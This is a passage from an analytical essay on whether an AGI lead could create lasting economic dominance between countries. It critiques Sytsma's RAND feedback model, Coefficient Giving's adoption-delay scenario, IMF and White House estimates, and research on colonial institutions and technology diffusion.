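The left side is the strength of the loop from deployment to technology and back, and the right side is the strength of the two forces that close the gaps. If the loop is stronger, any lead grows, however small. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel.

Hardware becomes the limit when the leader's advantage in deployment would otherwise exceed its advantage in hardware. The leader then learns only from the AI it can run, so the loop has to pass through investment: higher income buys more hardware, which allows more deployment, which improves technology and raises income again. The technology gap now widens if βΔh is greater than |λx|Δx. If capital adjusts quickly, the income gap is Δx + Δh, so the hardware gap widens if μ(Δx + Δh) is greater than |λh|Δh. By the same reasoning as before, both gaps can grow together only if

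βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Sytsma argues that a chip shortage, although it slows the leader down, can also protect its lead if only the leader is rich enough to overcome the shortage by building more capacity. In his plain-language summary, he applies this to DeepSeek: a follower that matches the best models through clever engineering still hasn't matched the leader's data centres or its use of AI across the economy. He adds that China is good at building infrastructure and deploying technology at scale, so this route to an advantage doesn't necessarily favour whoever has the best models.

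### RAND's "stable gap"

In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, the "stable gap", hardware determines whether the lead stays bounded. All three λ terms are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With ample hardware, βρ (0.08) is greater than λxλz (0.0225), so the lead grows without limit. When hardware is the constraint, βμ (0.01) is less than λx(λh + μ) (0.015), so the lead stays bounded. Sytsma calls the gap stable because he intends hardware to be the constraint in this case.

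The table shows both versions for a leader that starts with 60 percent more income per person, assuming that capital adjusts quickly. It also assumes that the lead already has the mix that the equations tend towards, either of technology and deployment or of technology and hardware.

| Year | Leader's income relative to follower's, ample hardware | Same ratio, binding hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
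| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 31 | 1.4 |
| 20 | about 800 | 1.35 |

The numbers in the left column grow so quickly because the equations apply to logarithms. Each time the logarithmic gap doubles, the ratio between the blocs is squared, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold and then sixteenfold. The difference between the blocs' growth rates therefore rises as the lead grows, much as in Davidson's equation.

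The stable case is close to the threshold at which the lead starts to grow. Sytsma found that the result holds when its parameters change by 20 percent, but raising μ from 0.05 to about 0.065 crosses that threshold. On his scale, that means spending roughly 6.5 percent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure rather than 5 percent. Both figures are far above the level of late 2025, when he estimated global cloud spending at a few tenths of a percent of world output.

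### What happened in 4,000 runs

Nobody knows the true values of β, ρ or μ for AGI, so Sytsma used a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times, drawing each parameter at random from a range for every run. He ran eight scenarios, combining head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months with fast and slow capital. The totals imply 500 runs per scenario.

In every scenario, about 20 percent of the runs converged. Between 39 and 62 percent, depending on the scenario, reached a hundredfold gap in income per person by year 20. The lowest share came from a three-month head start with slow capital, and the highest from a two-year head start with fast capital. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but barely changed how often the blocs converged. This is expected from the equations, in which whether the blocs diverge depends on the strength of the feedback and not on the size of the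 initial lead.

The remaining runs, between 16 and 38 percent depending on the scenario, met Sytsma's test for divergence without reaching a hundredfold gap. In these runs the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years, an ordinary difference between rich countries today. Sytsma counts them as cases of decisive economic advantage because the equations are unstable, but his own definition is much stricter. It requires that the follower can no longer do anything to restore the balance.

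Starting from parity, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to open a hundredfold gap in 20 years. With that gap and equal populations, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would have an annual hardware budget ten times the follower's annual output.

A hundredfold gap opened in 2,024 of the 4,000 runs, and 1,942 of those included an intelligence explosion. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and the development flywheel only 2. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an explosion and about 14.5 years without one. The fastest runs with an explosion took about 3 years.

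### How far the ranges decide the result

Sytsma concludes in his summary that "decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions." The counts don't support this very well. The figures in the next few paragraphs are calculated from RAND's tables, and Sytsma doesn't report them.

He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs, or 62.5 percent. Those runs assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. They could not converge, because when λx is positive the technology gap widens itself and no other term in the technology equation narrows it. At most about 37.5 percent of the runs could have converged, whatever the other parameters were.

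Of the roughly 1,500 runs without an explosion, about 56 percent converged and 82, or about 5 percent, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the runs with an explosion, about 78 percent reached that gap. The headline result is mostly an average of these two rates, weighted by how likely one thinks an explosion is.

| Share of runs that assume an explosion | Share reaching a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
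| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5% (RAND's range) | 51% |
| 100% | 78% |

The other ranges also affect the results. Sytsma drew β and ρ evenly from 0 to 1, so their product averages 0.25. Without an explosion, λxλz can be at most 0.30 × 0.36, or 0.108. With ample hardware, the average loop is therefore more than twice as strong as the strongest possible resistance, and about 86 percent of the draws without an explosion satisfy the flywheel condition. Pure flywheel runs are still rare because the leader nearly always runs short of hardware before the gap gets large. Sytsma instead attributes their rarity to the narrow conditions they need.

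The two terms are much closer when hardware is the binding constraint, with βμ averaging about 0.026 and λx(λh + μ) about 0.028. Just over half of the draws without an explosion satisfy the condition for convergence, or about 20 percent of all draws. The parameter ranges alone therefore imply nearly the same 20 percent as the simulation results.

Sytsma acknowledges the lack of evidence for β and ρ, and he chose wide ranges to avoid excluding important possibilities. This is a sensible way to find out which outcomes can happen. But the shares aren't probabilities, because a lack of measurements doesn't make every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

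#### Where the explosion comes from

The upper limit of 0.50 for λx comes from a short calculation. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI could do all AI research while hardware stayed fixed. They estimate that AI software has been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which in their model means that progress would keep accelerating. They think there are plausible ways around two obstacles, the limited computing power for experiments and the months it takes to train each new system.

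Sytsma uses their estimate that AI software currently improves as much each year as if computing power doubled every six months, or about 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. He assumes that automated research would make this four times as fast and that only the leader has it, so the leader gains an extra 4.2 a year. He then assumes that half of the software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up remains after imitation. Multiplying these gives 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.50.

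He has some evidence for the half, from estimates of how much AI progress comes from better algorithms, but none for the quarter, which is what Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed about. If followers copied nearly everything, the quarter would shrink towards zero.

Sytsma's use of the number is also a problem. In his calculation, the technology gap widens by 0.5 a year. But λx is a rate per unit of gap, so the model multiplies 0.5 by the current gap. The two rates are the same only when the gap is exactly 1, meaning that the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as its rival's. If the leader's technology started 65 percent better and the gap widened by a steady 0.5 a year, the leader would take about eight years to reach a hundredfold advantage. With λx at 0.5, it would take between four and five. An accelerating explosion could justify the faster version, but the calculation doesn't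 establish it.

Blocs can also share an explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models one in which neither leading bloc can sustain self-improvement alone, but advances passing between them push the whole network over the threshold. The network's reproduction number is about 1.15, and as with an epidemic, a value above 1 means the process sustains itself. In that model, a leader that cut off all exchange to protect its lead could end the explosion it hoped to profit from. The scenarios illustrate mechanisms and don't estimate how real blocs behave, so they don't refute Sytsma, but they do show that accelerating AI progress makes λx positive only if the gains stay with the leader.

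### Can the follower stop it?

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do. He took each run that reached a hundredfold gap, went back to the point where the leader's income was five times the follower's, changed some of the parameters, and reran the simulation from there.

The policy he calls full-stack denial combines tight controls on advanced chips with restrictions on the supply chains the leader needs to build more capacity. Ecosystem containment uses technical standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. Full-stack denial includes export controls, and people disagree about whether those count as coercion.

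| Policy | Strength | Hundredfold gaps averted by year 20, with an explosion | Without an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

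When medium denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 0.9 years with an explosion and 4.9 years without one. Sytsma attributes the difference to where the feedback operates. Without an explosion, the loop runs through hardware and deployment, and a follower can break it by weakening several links at once. With an explosion, the technology gap drives its own growth, so weakening the other links only slows the consequences.

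That explanation is right about the equations, but the size of the policies also matters. Medium denial subtracts 0.04 from λx, which averages 0.25 among draws with an explosion, so a policy that small will usually leave the explosion running. The table doesn't show whether a much harsher policy would also fail, and its right-hand column rests on only about 80 runs.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. With an explosion, strong denial averts about 25 percent of the extreme outcomes if the follower starts early enough, compared with 11.5 percent if it waits for a fivefold gap. This is partly because most of the compounding has already happened by the time the gap is fivefold. The leader's logarithmic gap must grow about seventeenfold to go from 10 percent richer to five times as rich, but it only has to triple from there to reach a hundred times as rich.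 The conclusion is weaker without an explosion, where strong denial works about equally well across a range of early starting points.

It's also odd for a follower to impose these policies, since governments usually think of chip controls as something a leader does to a follower. Here, a country with a fifth of its rival's income per person would have to withhold something the rival couldn't make for itself. A follower that controlled a company like ASML could try, and so could an alliance, but most countries would have nothing to withhold.

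The simulated policies also keep their full strength for the rest of the 20 years, which looks optimistic given Sytsma's own later work. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) considers how governments might keep dangerous AI capabilities away from untrustworthy actors. He argues that once someone has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware improves and knowledge spreads. Controls can therefore weaken even if nobody relaxes them, and they delay the spread of capabilities without guaranteeing permanent containment. If that holds for leading countries too, neither the leader nor its followers could keep technology from the other for long.

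### What the model leaves out

Of the many simplifications Sytsma lists, the most relevant to whether a lead would last is that every parameter stays constant for 20 years. Imitation closes the same fraction of the logarithmic gap each year, whether the follower is slightly behind or a hundred times behind. Sytsma notes that in reality a larger gap might speed up imitation because the follower has more to gain from it. He acknowledges in a footnote that fewer leads would then start to grow on their own, and those that did would settle at a very large but finite size. An explosion might also run out, and a λx of 0.4 would matter much less if it lasted three years rather than twenty.

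Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace people in every task, which removes the weak links that Jones and Tonetti expect to slow growth. In an appendix, he relaxes this assumption and finds that decisive economic advantage remains possible. But while people still do much of the work, extra AI raises output less, so the feedback through deployment is weaker. The simulation also has only one good, so the price of what AI makes can't fall relative to everything else.

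*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) starts from a similar point but reaches a result more favourable to the follower. It compares the United States and China using simulated economic agents. The United States keeps a stable lead as long as AI is a tool that helps people work. When AI becomes an independent producer, growth depends more on the number and capability of a country's AI agents, and China could catch up because both are rising quickly there. Whether replacing workers with AI favours the leader therefore depends on which country is assumed to add AI workers faster.

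Trade is almost absent from Sytsma's model. He includes technology transfer in the λ terms but does not model the goods, licences, investments or migrants that would carry it. He also leaves out third countries and alliances. The followers are already a single bloc in the model, but the leader's share of world output doesn't affect the results, so the model can't be used to test Davidson's threshold of one half.

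The model also measures income per person. If the follower has four times as many people as the leader, a hundredfold lead in income per person is a 25-fold lead in total output, which would still be overwhelming. But a leader that was 30 percent richer per person, as the average leader was in the slowly diverging runs, would have only about a third of the follower's total output.

Sytsma also assumes that both blocs can deploy AGI safely and keep it under control. He presents his results as conditional on this assumption, and as a description of how competition might work rather than a forecast.

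He states that a decisive economic advantage does not imply that the leader can compel anyone by force, or that wealth settles political outcomes. Those depend on institutions, deterrence and government choices, on which he takes no position. He doesn't claim that the advantage is permanent either. The report's preface describes falling behind as essentially permanent, but its conclusion says that regimes can shift and that rivals can in principle contest an advantage. The equations also contain only the gaps between the leader and the follower, not the follower's absolute income. A follower could end up a hundred times poorer than the leader while growing richer every year, and it would still have whatever weapons it started with.

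## Slow adoption as a cause of inequality between countries

In 1800, income per person in Britain was about five times as high as in Mali. It is now about 25 times as high, even though the technology of the Industrial Revolution eventually reached both countries. These figures appear in *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a blog post by a grantmaker at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. The grantmaker expects AI to widen such gaps again, even without an intelligence explosion or a leader that keeps its technology secret. It would be enough for poor countries to start using AI productively some years after rich ones, while growth is speeding up.

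### How late and how much

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) measures the spread of 25 major technologies, from spinning spindles to the internet, through 139 countries over two centuries. It distinguishes the lag, which is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, from the intensity, which is how much of it the country goes on to use relative to the size of its economy. For example, a country that imports its first tractor early but still does most of its farming by hand has a short lag and a low intensity.

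Comin and Mestieri inferred both the arrival date and the intensity of use from the shape of a curve. If you plot a country's telephone lines relative to its GDP on a logarithmic scale, the curve rises steeply at first and then straightens out. The curves of different countries look much alike, but some lie further to the right and some lie lower. A curve further to the right means that telephones arrived later. The bend shows when they arrived, because growth in telephone use slows sharply only while telephones are new. The height of the curve shows the intensity, once Comin and Mestieri have removed the effects of income and general trends. They express intensity relative to the average of 17 Western countries, including Japan.

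The method works only if the curves bend in the same way in every country. When Comin and Mestieri let the bend differ between countries, they could not reject the hypothesis of a common shape in 94 percent of cases. They also discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise, often because the data did not cover the part of the curve that bends.

Their fitted trends imply the following values, with lags in years after invention:

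| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag in other countries | Intensity in other countries, relative to Western ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 | 79 | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 | 34 | 37% |
| 1983 | 11 | 14 | 24% |

New technologies now reach poor countries only a few years after rich ones, but the gap in how much people use them has widened. The trend in intensity is weak, though, explaining only 11 percent of the variation outside the West. Averaged over all countries, the intensity of use of cars, tractors and harvesters was between 24 and 30 percent of the Western level. For personal computers, mobile phones and the internet, it was between 47 and 55 percent. AI's effect on inequality between countries therefore depends a good deal on whether its use spreads more like that of phones or tractors.

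To see what these patterns would do to incomes, Comin and Mestieri put them into a growth model in which growth at the technological frontier jumps from 0.2 percent a year to 2 percent in 1765. The ratio of Western to non-Western income then grows 2.95-fold between 1820 and 2000. The actual increase was 3.9-fold, so the model reproduces about 75 percent of it. (In a 2013 draft, Comin and Mestieri had put the share at 80 percent.)

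With lags and intensities frozen at their pre-industrial levels, the income ratio in the model still roughly doubled, because the same delay left non-Western countries further behind in income once growth had sped up. In another run, lags shortened as they did in reality while intensities stayed fixed, and the income ratio in 2000 was almost the same as in 1820. In the model, then, the income gap widened in the twentieth century because non-Western countries used new technologies less intensively, not because they adopted them later.

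This is an accounting exercise, and Comin and Mestieri leave open why poor countries use new technologies so little. They looked at whether newer technologies need more capital and found no such pattern. Whatever made these countries poor, whether institutions, trade or colonial rule, could also have kept them from buying machines.

### The cost of a delay

Suppose a follower repeats the leader's path exactly, D years later. Its output today is then what the leader's output was D years ago. If the leader has grown at a rate g since then, its output has multiplied by (1 + g) in each of those years, so

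leader's output / follower's output = (1 + g)^D

| Delay | 2% growth | 5% growth | 18% growth | 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.06 | 1.16 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 years | 1.22 | 1.63 | 5.2 | 14 |
| 20 years | 1.49 | 2.65 | 27 | 190 |

If economies grow 2 percent a year, a delay in adoption has to last 81 years to make the leader five times as rich as the follower, but at 18 percent a delay of less than ten years is enough.

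The ratio rises only while growth is speeding up. Once both countries are growing at 18 percent, it stays at 5.2, and if growth later falls back to 2 percent, it returns to 1.22 within ten years. If the follower was already poorer for other reasons, the delay multiplies the existing gap. With a ten-year delay throughout, a leader that is ten times as rich as a follower when both grow at 2 percent will be about 43 times as rich when both grow at 18 percent.

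### Why poor countries would adopt AI later

Coefficient Giving gives four reasons to expect poor countries to adopt AI later. Rich economies do more cognitive work, such as banking, law and software, which AI will probably automate first. Poor countries have less money for machines and pay higher interest on loans. They also lack many of the things that make automation useful, such as reliable electricity and managers who can reorganise a firm. Finally, their wages are lower, so replacing workers saves less money. If a robot that replaces one worker costs $50,000 a year, an employer in Seattle who pays that worker $65,000 would save $15,000, while an employer in Lilongwe, Malawi, who pays $2,000 would lose $48,000.

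At that price, the robot is a bad purchase for the employer in Lilongwe, who will delay buying it even without an export ban or a threat.

The length of the delay follows from how fast machines get cheaper. Suppose a machine has just become worth buying in the leading country, while the ratio of machine costs to wages is ten times less favourable in the follower. The machine's cost must fall by a factor of ten before the follower buys it too. That takes about 3.3 halvings, because 2^3.3 is roughly 10. If costs halve every three years, the delay is ten years. In general,

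D = h × log₂(c)

where h is the number of years in which machine costs halve and c is the follower's cost disadvantage. The Seattle and Lilongwe wages differ by a factor of 32.5, which would make the delay about 15 years.

Coefficient Giving sets the delay and the growth rate separately, but they probably aren't independent. If machine costs halved every year, a tenfold disadvantage would delay the follower by only 3.3 years, and at 18 percent growth the leader would be 1.7 times as rich instead of 5.2 times. More generally, if machine costs halve every h years and output doubles every d years, a c-fold disadvantage makes the leader c^(h/d) times as rich. The gap therefore depends on how quickly machines get cheaper compared with how quickly output grows, just as Davidson and Kokotajlo's dispute was about whether copying would keep pace with invention. The delay could also get longer, because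 investors would probably move their money to the fast-growing countries and push up interest rates everywhere else.

#### Ten years or three?

Coefficient Giving settles on a ten-year delay, based partly on Comin and Mestieri. It cites them as finding that poor countries got the internet roughly six years after rich ones. In the original paper, however, six years is the average lag for all countries, counted from the internet's invention. For a technology of that age, the gap between the West and the rest is only about three years in the paper's fitted trends. At 18 percent growth, a three-year delay would make the leader 1.6 times as rich as the follower.

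The ten years therefore depend mostly on how slowly poor countries put a technology to full use after it arrives. Coefficient Giving notes that smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa, and that AI in production will need much more expensive equipment than a phone. That is reasonable, but light use and late use have different effects. In Comin and Mestieri's model, a country that always uses technology half as intensively as the leader is poorer by a fixed proportion, whatever the growth rate. Only the income gap caused by a delay widens as growth speeds up. If poor countries' problem with AI turns out to be light use, the resulting gap won't depend on how fast growth is.

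Rasmus Andersen, who writes the *AGI Growth Atlas* and commented on a draft of the post, thinks a ten-year delay is too optimistic. He argues that many poor countries never completed the leader's path, and that much of the world still doesn't have full use of electricity. The few that did catch up used low wages to break into export industries and then reinvested what they earned. AI might close that route by automating the low-wage work. Coefficient Giving accepts that the model's assumptions are probably too favorable to poor countries. If those countries ended up with permanently slower growth, the gap would keep widening. If a follower's growth settled at 16 percent a year and the leader's at 18 percent, the leader's economy would double relative to the follower's about every 40 years.

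### The fivefold shortfall

The model itself treats the economy as a collection of tasks, each done by people or by machines:

Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1 − f))^(1 − f)

When machines do 40 percent of tasks, doubling the number of machines while keeping the same number of workers raises output by about 32 percent. When machines do 90 percent of tasks, it raises output by 87 percent, and when they do all tasks, it doubles output. Building more machines therefore adds more to output as machines do a larger share of tasks, and growth speeds up.

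In Coefficient Giving's central scenario, the leading economies go from today's level of automation to full automation in 15 years. The automated share rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest tasks remain. Under full automation the economy grows at 18 percent a year, a figure from a 2024 paper by Korinek and Suh. Poor countries follow the same path ten years later.

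The scenario covers the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, whose average income is $4,200. After 25 years, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. The lost income adds up to about $1.2 quadrillion in present value, or roughly 11 years of current world output. Each year cut from the delay is worth about $42.6 trillion.

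A hand calculation roughly reproduces the fivefold figure. Over the 25 years, poor countries go through the same 15-year transition whether they start early or late. In the other ten years, early adopters grow at 18 percent a year while late adopters grow at the old rate. If the old rate is 2 percent, the early adopters finish 4.3 times as rich as the late adopters with annual compounding, or about five times as rich with continuous compounding. The result depends almost entirely on the ten-year delay and the 18 percent growth rate, and hardly at all on the length of the transition.

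The calculation compares poor countries that adopt AI late with the same countries adopting it at once, not with the leader. The gap with the leader is the result multiplied by the inequality that already exists. If the leader starts out ten times as rich and everyone would otherwise have grown at the same rate, it finishes about 50 times as rich. Coefficient Giving blurs this distinction at one point by describing a future in which the income gap "freezes at roughly 5x". The poor countries in the scenario still get much richer in absolute terms.

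### Whether the gap would last

Coefficient Giving considers four possible outcomes after the 25 years. In the "plateau", growth stays high everywhere and the gap never closes. In the "fade", growth slows in the leading countries while poor countries are still finishing their own boom, so they catch up. In the "singularity", growth keeps accelerating and the gap widens enormously. In the "convergence", poor countries grow faster than rich ones and close the gap while growth is still high.

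The gap between countries would stay at its plateau only if growth stayed very fast forever. At 18 percent a year, output would increase about 15-million-fold in a century. Davidson expects growth to stop when the leader reaches the limits of technology, and even people who think those limits are remote would find it hard to believe that 18 percent growth could last several centuries. When growth slows, the gap will shrink, unless something other than the delay is holding the poor countries back. This could still take a very long time by the standards of anyone living through it.

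Poor countries would catch up with rich ones only if most of the gains came from ideas, which they can copy for free. Coefficient Giving doubts that most of the gains would come from ideas, because in the model they come from machines, which somebody has to pay for. But in the model machines must also keep getting cheaper, and a cheaper design is itself an idea that poor countries could copy without having paid for the research.

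The singularity is the only one of the four that bears directly on dominance. Coefficient Giving cites a 2021 argument by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, that a temporary advantage could let some group lock in its power for billions of years. A singularity might also create so much wealth that the initial differences stopped mattering. The post skips this future because its author finds it too hard to think about, so the model doesn't cover how a richer country would turn its income into control.

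### Objections

Some readers will think 18 percent is far too high. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, AI experts expected growth of about 5 percent a year in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly, and economists expected less. At 5 percent, a ten-year delay costs poor countries about a quarter of their potential income, instead of four fifths. Coefficient Giving replies that those experts weren't assuming full automation, and that people who expected a lot from AI have predicted the past five years better than people who didn't. The first point is fair, but it means the fivefold shortfall depends on robots that can do nearly all physical work within 15 years. Coefficient Giving concedes that without such robots the main point matters much less. Poor countries, most of which have plenty of young workers, could then sell manual work that machines couldn't do.

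Others think that AI will spread faster than earlier technologies did. Africa overtook the United States in digital payments, and a Nigerian chemical plant that can't find engineers might be able to use an AI model instead. Coefficient Giving calls this a reason for hope but doesn't think it can overcome the other obstacles. It gives much the same reply to the idea that rich countries might regulate AI so heavily that poor ones catch up. It doesn't estimate the size of either effect, so it's hard to judge how much they could shorten the delay.

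Poor countries could still gain through trade, because richer customers abroad would want more of what they sell. But Ethiopia's garment industry would gain little if robots can also sew. Coefficient Giving expects the extra demand to be mainly for minerals, energy and tourism. Davidson's argument that American AI would raise production in foreign factories applies much more to Germany than to Mali, which has few factories.

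### Official estimates

Economists at the International Monetary Fund predict the same kind of inequality on a much smaller scale. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) uses the Fund's model of the world economy to estimate the effects of AI over ten years. A country's gain depends on its exposure (how much of its work AI can affect), its preparedness (including skills, institutions and digital infrastructure) and its access to chips, data and AI systems. About 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed, compared with 26 percent in low-income countries.

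In these simulations, AI raises world output by 1.3 to nearly 4 percent. American output rises by 1.9 to 5.6 percent, the largest gain of any region, while China's gain is near the middle because China relies more on manufacturing. Advanced economies gain up to about twice as much as low-income countries. If poor countries have limited access to AI, its effect on American growth is more than three times its effect on theirs. Export controls could limit their access, and people disagree about whether such controls count as coercion. Better preparation in poor countries narrows the difference but does not remove it. A Bank for International Settlements working paper, *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, also finds that advanced economies are likely to gain more in the short run.

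The "more than three times" figure is a ratio between small numbers. Even if AI raised American output by 5.6 percent and did nothing for a country 25 times poorer, the ratio between them would only rise from 25 to 26.4. Cerutti and colleagues also find that the currencies of advanced economies could lose value, because AI would make services such as health care and education cheaper there. The change would then be even smaller at market exchange rates. They describe their results as scenarios and acknowledge that real adoption may not follow the patterns they assumed. Their model leaves out AGI-style automation, so it can't be used to judge whether Coefficient Giving's scenario is right, but nothing like that scenario follows from the model's more modest assumptions about AI.

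The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI will cause a second Great Divergence. The first began when the industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. The paper doesn't offer a forecast, but it lists published estimates of AI's effect on GDP, ranging from about 1 percent to more than 45 percent. Each estimate covers either the United States or the whole world. Without separate figures for poor countries, the list can't show whether the gap between rich and poor countries would widen.

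The Council of Economic Advisers also treats AGI as mostly outside the scope of its analysis, but it mentions a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines can do every human task and the economy grows by 45 percent a year. At that rate, a ten-year delay would make the leader 41 times as rich as the follower. These sources therefore disagree mostly about growth, but they all expect poor countries to benefit less from AI at first.

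The Council describes the last 25 years as a "great convergence", in which many developing countries grew faster than the richest ones. Comin and Mestieri's comparison of incomes stops in 2000, so it misses this period. The Council's economists point out that many developing countries skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones, and might use AI through smartphones in a similar way. The long widening of income gaps that began with the Industrial Revolution may not be a good guide to the future, though Mali is still far behind.

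### Many countries ahead

The Council writes of "American AI dominance" but measures it by investment, performance and adoption. A country can lead on all three and still have several strong rivals, and slow adoption in poor countries wouldn't remove those rivals. Coefficient Giving counts China among the leaders and expects it to keep racing with the United States and Europe.

The delays among those leaders look much shorter. The Council cites a Microsoft estimate that the best Israeli model is only 11 months behind the best American one, with China, France, South Korea, Britain and Canada also in the top group. Productive use could lag by longer. But if it also lagged by 11 months, the United States would gain an advantage of only about 16 percent from being first, assuming 18 percent growth.

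The 5.4 billion people in Coefficient Giving's scenario now produce about $23 trillion a year, roughly a fifth of the world's $110 trillion. If their share fell to zero and the leading economies all grew at the same rate, a country that produces a quarter of world output today would produce about 31 percent. It would be far richer than Mali and could probably get its way there with little effort, but it would still produce well under half of world output.

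## Other explanations of lasting inequality

Economists have offered many explanations for why poor countries adopt new machines late and use them so little, and these have different implications for an AI leader. If a country is poor because Europeans conquered it, its poverty is evidence about the effects of force. If its own officials or guilds keep new technology out, a leader could pull ahead without force, but only of countries that block it themselves. Only explanations in which the leader's own advantage keeps capable followers behind directly support the possibility of peaceful dominance.

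### Conquest and the institutions it left

*The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001) argues that Europeans built different institutions depending on whether they could survive in a place. Where they could settle, as in Canada and New Zealand, they wanted secure property and limits on government. Where malaria and yellow fever killed them, they set up states to extract wealth. The elites who took over at independence often kept the system and took the wealth for themselves. Guatemala, for example, brought back forced labour to grow coffee and kept it until 1945.

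A correlation between good institutions and high incomes can't show that the institutions caused the incomes, because rich countries can also afford better courts. Economists avoid this problem by using an instrument, something that affected institutions in the past but has no other effect on income today. Acemoglu and colleagues used the death rates of European soldiers, sailors and bishops in the colonies between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. They argue that the diseases behind these deaths did much less harm to local adults, who had acquired immunity. In Bengal and Madras, 70 to 170 of every thousand British soldiers died each year, compared with 11 to 13 of every thousand local soldiers in the same army.

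Across 64 former colonies, the old death rates explained 27 percent of the variation in how well governments protected investors from expropriation between 1985 and 1995, scored from 0 to 10. Each extra point multiplied income per person by about 2.6. Nigeria scored 5.6 and Chile, which was then more than eleven times as rich, scored 7.8. The estimate implies that institutions as good as Chile's could eventually raise Nigeria's income about sevenfold. In the working-paper version, Acemoglu and colleagues attributed about three quarters of the income differences among former colonies to institutions.

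The death rates are the weak point. Albouy (2008), in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, a critique that reuses the title, found that only 28 of the 64 rates came from the country they were used for. The rates for Angola and Uganda came from a French campaign in Mali. The rates for sixteen Latin American countries came from the deaths of 19 bishops, multiplied by 4.25 to make them comparable with soldiers' deaths. The data also mixed soldiers in barracks with soldiers on campaign, who die of disease far more often, and the campaign rates tended to be used for countries that are now poor. When Albouy dropped the borrowed rates and controlled for the source of the rest, the link between death rates and institutions virtually disappeared, and the range of effects consistent with the data was often infinite.

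In their reply, *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further* (2011), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson agreed that some of their mortality rates were too high. They capped every rate at 250 deaths per thousand, which a leading nineteenth-century authority had given as the maximum for the unhealthiest places. With the cap, their result holds even in Albouy's 28 countries. They called it arbitrary to discard almost 60 percent of the sample and pointed out that Albouy's results depend heavily on one unusual country, the Gambia. The dispute continued after the three economists won the Nobel Prize in 2024. A blog post from that October, *Controversy over recently honored claims* (2024), relays a colleague's report that many economists still doubt the data, the instrument and the selection of cases.

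The cap addresses much of the complaint about outliers, but not another of Albouy's objections. Settlers in Canada or the United States brought their whole civilization with them, including skills and trading connections, so property rights may not be what made those places rich. It seems safe to conclude that the colonies where Europeans settled are richer today and that institutions are one plausible reason.

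Some of the extraction was enormous. One historian cited by Acemoglu and colleagues estimates that France took half of Dahomey's GDP between 1905 and 1914. Another finds that Britain kept £2.4 million in taxes from the copper mines of Northern Rhodesia in the 1930s and gave back £136,000 in development grants.

Melissa Dell's *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010) isolates the effect of forced labour better. From 1573 to 1812, Spain made villages in part of what is now Peru and Bolivia send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines, under a system called the mita. Dell compared districts just inside the mita boundary with those just outside. Because neighbouring districts have similar land and the same national laws, a sudden difference at the boundary probably comes from the mita. She found that household consumption was about 25 percent lower inside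 the boundary, almost two centuries after the mita ended. She argues that this is because Spain kept large landowners out of the mita districts to protect its supply of labour, and landowners elsewhere later secured roads for their areas.

Both sides of that boundary were under Spanish rule, so the comparison can't measure what colonial rule did to Peru as a whole. A 25 percent difference is also small beside the 25-fold gap between Britain and Mali. But the study shows that the effects of coercion can last for centuries after it stops. An AI leader that used force once could therefore look peaceful long afterwards while still benefiting from that force. None of this is evidence that a leader could get the same results by trade alone.

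### Barriers inside the follower

Parente and Prescott, in *Monopoly rights*, blame insiders in each industry. In their model, the people who supply labour or other inputs to an established production process act as a single seller. Dockworkers who control the hand-loading of ships, for instance, can charge more than they could under competition. They lose that income if the port installs container cranes, so they have reason to resist the cranes. The economy ends up with inferior technology, which it also uses inefficiently. Parente and Prescott find that abolishing such monopolies could roughly triple output without extra inputs.

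That figure is for a model economy, and a real country's gain would depend on how many of its industries work this way. Even tripling Mali's income would leave Britain about eight times as rich. Leading countries have insiders too. If American doctors and lawyers could keep AI out of their professions while Chinese ones couldn't, the barrier would hold back the country with the better AI.

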